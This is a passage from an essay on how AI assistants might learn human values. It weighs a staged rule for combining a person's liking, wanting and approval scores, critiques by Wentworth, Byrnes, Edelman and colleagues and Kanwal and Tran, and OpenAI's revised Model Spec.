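On the reading where the threshold of 0 applies to approval, the rule can rank a better option lower. An option with scores (−4.5, −4.5, −1) has a lowest score above −5 and an approval score below 0, so the rule uses its approval score, −1. An option with scores (−4, −4, 0.5) is better on all three, but its approval score is above 0, so the rule uses the average, −2.5.

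If the threshold applies to the lowest score, the option (−1, −1, 10) gets its approval score, 10. The option (0.5, 0.5, 11) beats it on all three, but no longer has a negative score, so it gets the average, 4. (This pair needs a scale that goes slightly above 10, but (−1, −1, 9) and (0.5, 0.5, 10) give the same result, with 9 against about 3.7.)

In both cases, the score can drop sharply when the rule switches from approval to the average, because the average also includes liking and wanting. This fault is easy to fix under the first reading. An option that reaches the last stage has an approval score of at least 0 and no score below −5, so its average is at least about −3.3. If the rule adds 4 to every average, every option in the last stage scores above 0 and every option in an earlier stage scores below 0. An option that beats another on all three scores can't be in an earlier stage,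 so it now always ranks higher.

The repair guarantees unanimity, but it turns even a mild disapproval into an absolute veto. Suppose Anna loves a kind of chocolate but slightly disapproves of eating it, so that it scores (9, 9, −0.1). The repaired rule gives it −0.1. A tedious chore that scores (−5, −5, 0) gets −3.3 + 4, or about 0.7, and so ranks above the chocolate. A designer could make the change between stages more gradual, but she would still have to decide how much pleasure a small disapproval can cancel.

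The more promising part of the proposal is comparing the three sources of evidence, which doesn't require a formula. A system with one source can hardly tell when that source is misleading, but a system with three can notice when they disagree, then ask the person about it or help her think it through. Scrolling is an obvious case, with a wanting score of 8 and an approval score of −6. An AI that finds such a conflict could stop and report it or combine the scores anyway. Asking Anna about her evenings takes little effort, but asking may be impossible when the system has to decide within a second.

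The proposal also suggests asking people how they want a system to combine their scores, and adjusting the rule for each situation. That seems sensible, but it means that people's approval determines the weights. If Anna tells the assistant to give her pleasure more weight on Fridays, it gets more weight because she approves of that. Another reader wondered whether a system that began with approval alone would neglect what people like and want, or whether it would turn out well because people approve of enjoying themselves. The answer depends on how much people approve of their own pleasures.

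### Where approval comes from

Following people's approval can sometimes harm them. Wentworth, in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, describes people who are ashamed of their sexual tastes because they have absorbed the message that such tastes are wrong. They still have the tastes, and they "tie themselves in knots". An assistant that followed approval would help them suppress something harmless. Under the staged rule, a man who loves trashy novels and is ashamed of them might give them (8, 7, −6), and the rule would reject them because their approval score is −6, the same as for Anna's scrolling. A veto strong enough to stop a compulsion would therefore also block a pleasure that someone has merely learned to be ashamed of. The plain average does better here, giving the novels 3 and the scrolling 0.3.

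Byrnes has a theory of why approval is so open to social influence. He thinks the brain has an innate drive, which he calls *Approval Reward*, that makes it pleasant to be approved of by people we admire, or just to imagine their approval. On his account, pride is this pleasure felt when nobody else is there, and someone who takes pride in honesty has admired at least one person who thought honesty was good.

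Other people's approval may affect which motives people regard as their own. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If his friends admire walkers, he will say that he really wants to walk but is addicted to his silly book. If they admire readers, he will say that he really wants to read but gets restless. His two motives are the same in both cases, but he approves of a different one, so a system that took his approval as final would be learning what his friends admire.

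The theory is speculative because the brain circuit behind it is a hypothesis. But the example doesn't depend on the circuit, and most people will know someone like this man. It also suggests that approving is less separate from liking than the three scores make it seem, because people may approve of a thing partly because they enjoy imagining how they look doing it.

Social influence shapes what people want as well as what they approve of, though. Byrnes, the commenter who told Wentworth about the 12-year-old girl and her crop tops, used her to show that absorbed norms can feel like desires. Her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue and she rolls her eyes, so she hasn't absorbed that norm. She arranges her pillows in a way she has never discussed with anyone, and that desire is her own. Her taste in clothes came from older teenagers, but she feels it as a desire and would be insulted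 if someone told her she was copying. Another commenter mentioned Communists who longed for communism so much that they endured hardship and torture for it.

So a system can't avoid the influence of social pressure by learning from liking or wanting instead. But approval also reflects norms that a person has accepted as standards without ever coming to enjoy them. Some of these are worth keeping. Wentworth himself warns against living like Albert, a character who rejects everything society has told him is good and does whatever appeals to him at the moment. Albert's friends shut him out for breaking the rules, or he ends up broke.

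Companies can shape approval too. Suppose Anna's video app starts showing her clips that describe an evening on the phone as self-care. After some months she judges such evenings well spent, and her approval score for scrolling rises from −6 to 4. A veto based on her approval would no longer block scrolling, and asking Anna what she thinks now wouldn't change that.

### Representing the reasons behind a value

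One response is to give up scores. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues, as Sotala does, that preferences leave out why people choose as they do. A preference ordering can't represent that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or cares about her health so she can be there for her children.

Economists have tried to correct people's preferences, for example by leaving out choices people make while addicted or adjusting for bias and missing information. Edelman and colleagues reply that each correction relies on a normative assumption from outside the theory. The three scores also leave out people's reasons. They show that Anna rates visiting her friend a 9, but not that she visits out of loyalty, so a system couldn't use them to work out what she would think about telephoning instead.

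They also criticize writing values down as ordinary text and relying on a language model to interpret it, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which guides the model with a written list of principles, and OpenAI's Model Spec. They say unstructured text causes trouble when vague principles are applied to new cases, as when AI moderators ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

A proposed alternative, *thick models of value*, must separate values such as love, responsibility and community from other signals, such as tastes, fads and addictions. The models must also represent values that people hold together, such as trust within a community, and keep the reasons behind each value so that a system can apply it in situations nobody foresaw. For example, an assistant with such a model might learn that a user who asks about health is seeking vitality and joy rather than the longest possible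 life.

Edelman and colleagues want companies and markets to use these models as well as AI systems. In their account of social media, a user's desire for connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommendation system, then a daily user count for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. Giving Anna's video app a better model of her would do her little good if the app's owners still paid for minutes watched.

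A model that contains a person's reasons improves on approval scores because it can distinguish someone who has reconsidered what matters to her from someone who has drifted under pressure or manipulation. Anna, who now calls scrolling self-care, would have to give a reason, and a system could check whether she endorses that reason after learning where it came from.

But applying the first requirement takes a judgment about which values are legitimate. Edelman and colleagues want to pick out what "most people would recognize" as legitimate values, and most people have at times refused to recognize harmless ways of living. The requirement may also give enjoyment too little weight. If tastes are only a signal to filter out, it's unclear whether Anna's fondness for the piano would count unless she can connect it to something weightier, such as beauty or skill. Edelman and colleagues describe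 the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, so nobody knows yet how it would handle such cases.

### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran object to treating a person's preferences as a fixed target, because they think AI systems help form those preferences whether or not anyone intends it. For example, YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. Kanwal and Tran therefore describe alignment as a control problem, in which a system's actions change both the world and the person who evaluates it, and the aim is to regulate how her preferences change over time.

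They want that path to meet five conditions. A person's values should stay coherent as they change, she should endorse the changes on reflection, they should rest on accurate beliefs, limits should protect her from manipulation, and she should keep the power to choose when the future is uncertain. Approval is only one of these conditions, and it applies to the change as well as the result. Under this approach, an assistant would have to ask whether Anna endorses the way she came to like or approve of scrolling.

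Kanwal and Tran don't think that all shaping of preferences is wrong. Schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people want fewer cigarettes. They also cite research on how unequal power affects what people prefer, for instance about work and care. A woman brought up to put everyone else first may sincerely endorse that preference on reflection and feel guilty about anything else. Her endorsement alone can't show that nothing went wrong, so their other conditions are needed too. A system would also have to weigh the five conditions when they conflict, which is as hard a problem as weighing liking against approving.

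### What the developers say

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values, not just interpret specific instructions. The aim is for them to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

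The Spec rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company's description of the first as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Neither pleasure nor time spent with the product is among the five values. "What matters to them" is closer to approving than to liking, but it can include a pleasant evening if that is what someone wants.

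The Spec doesn't combine scores. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) recounts the Spec's example of a user comparing job offers. The model may use a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes that assumption visible and lets the user correct it. This resembles the best idea in the 2018 proposal, asking when the evidence is unclear. The Spec also guards against flattery. Users can ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it guesses they want to hear it.

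Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, publishes a constitution for its models, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes as a written set of principles that guides how the models behave and makes the values behind them more transparent. Both companies rely on written principles and on their models' ability to interpret them, a method Edelman and colleagues consider too loose. But written principles are easy for outsiders to read and criticize, unlike a set of learned scores, which hardly anyone could check.

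OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect its published Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train the values into them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the revision similar to the old version in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases.

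The job offers are arguably an example of this, since nothing the user says conflicts with her earlier wish for predictable hours. Anna's case would be harder. Suppose she tells her assistant at breakfast that she wants to scroll less, and at eleven that night asks it to find her something to watch. She intends both, and she said the second more recently. The assistant could remind her of what she said at breakfast and then do as she asks. That respects her choice and takes only a few seconds, but after several hundred nights she may stop reading the reminder.
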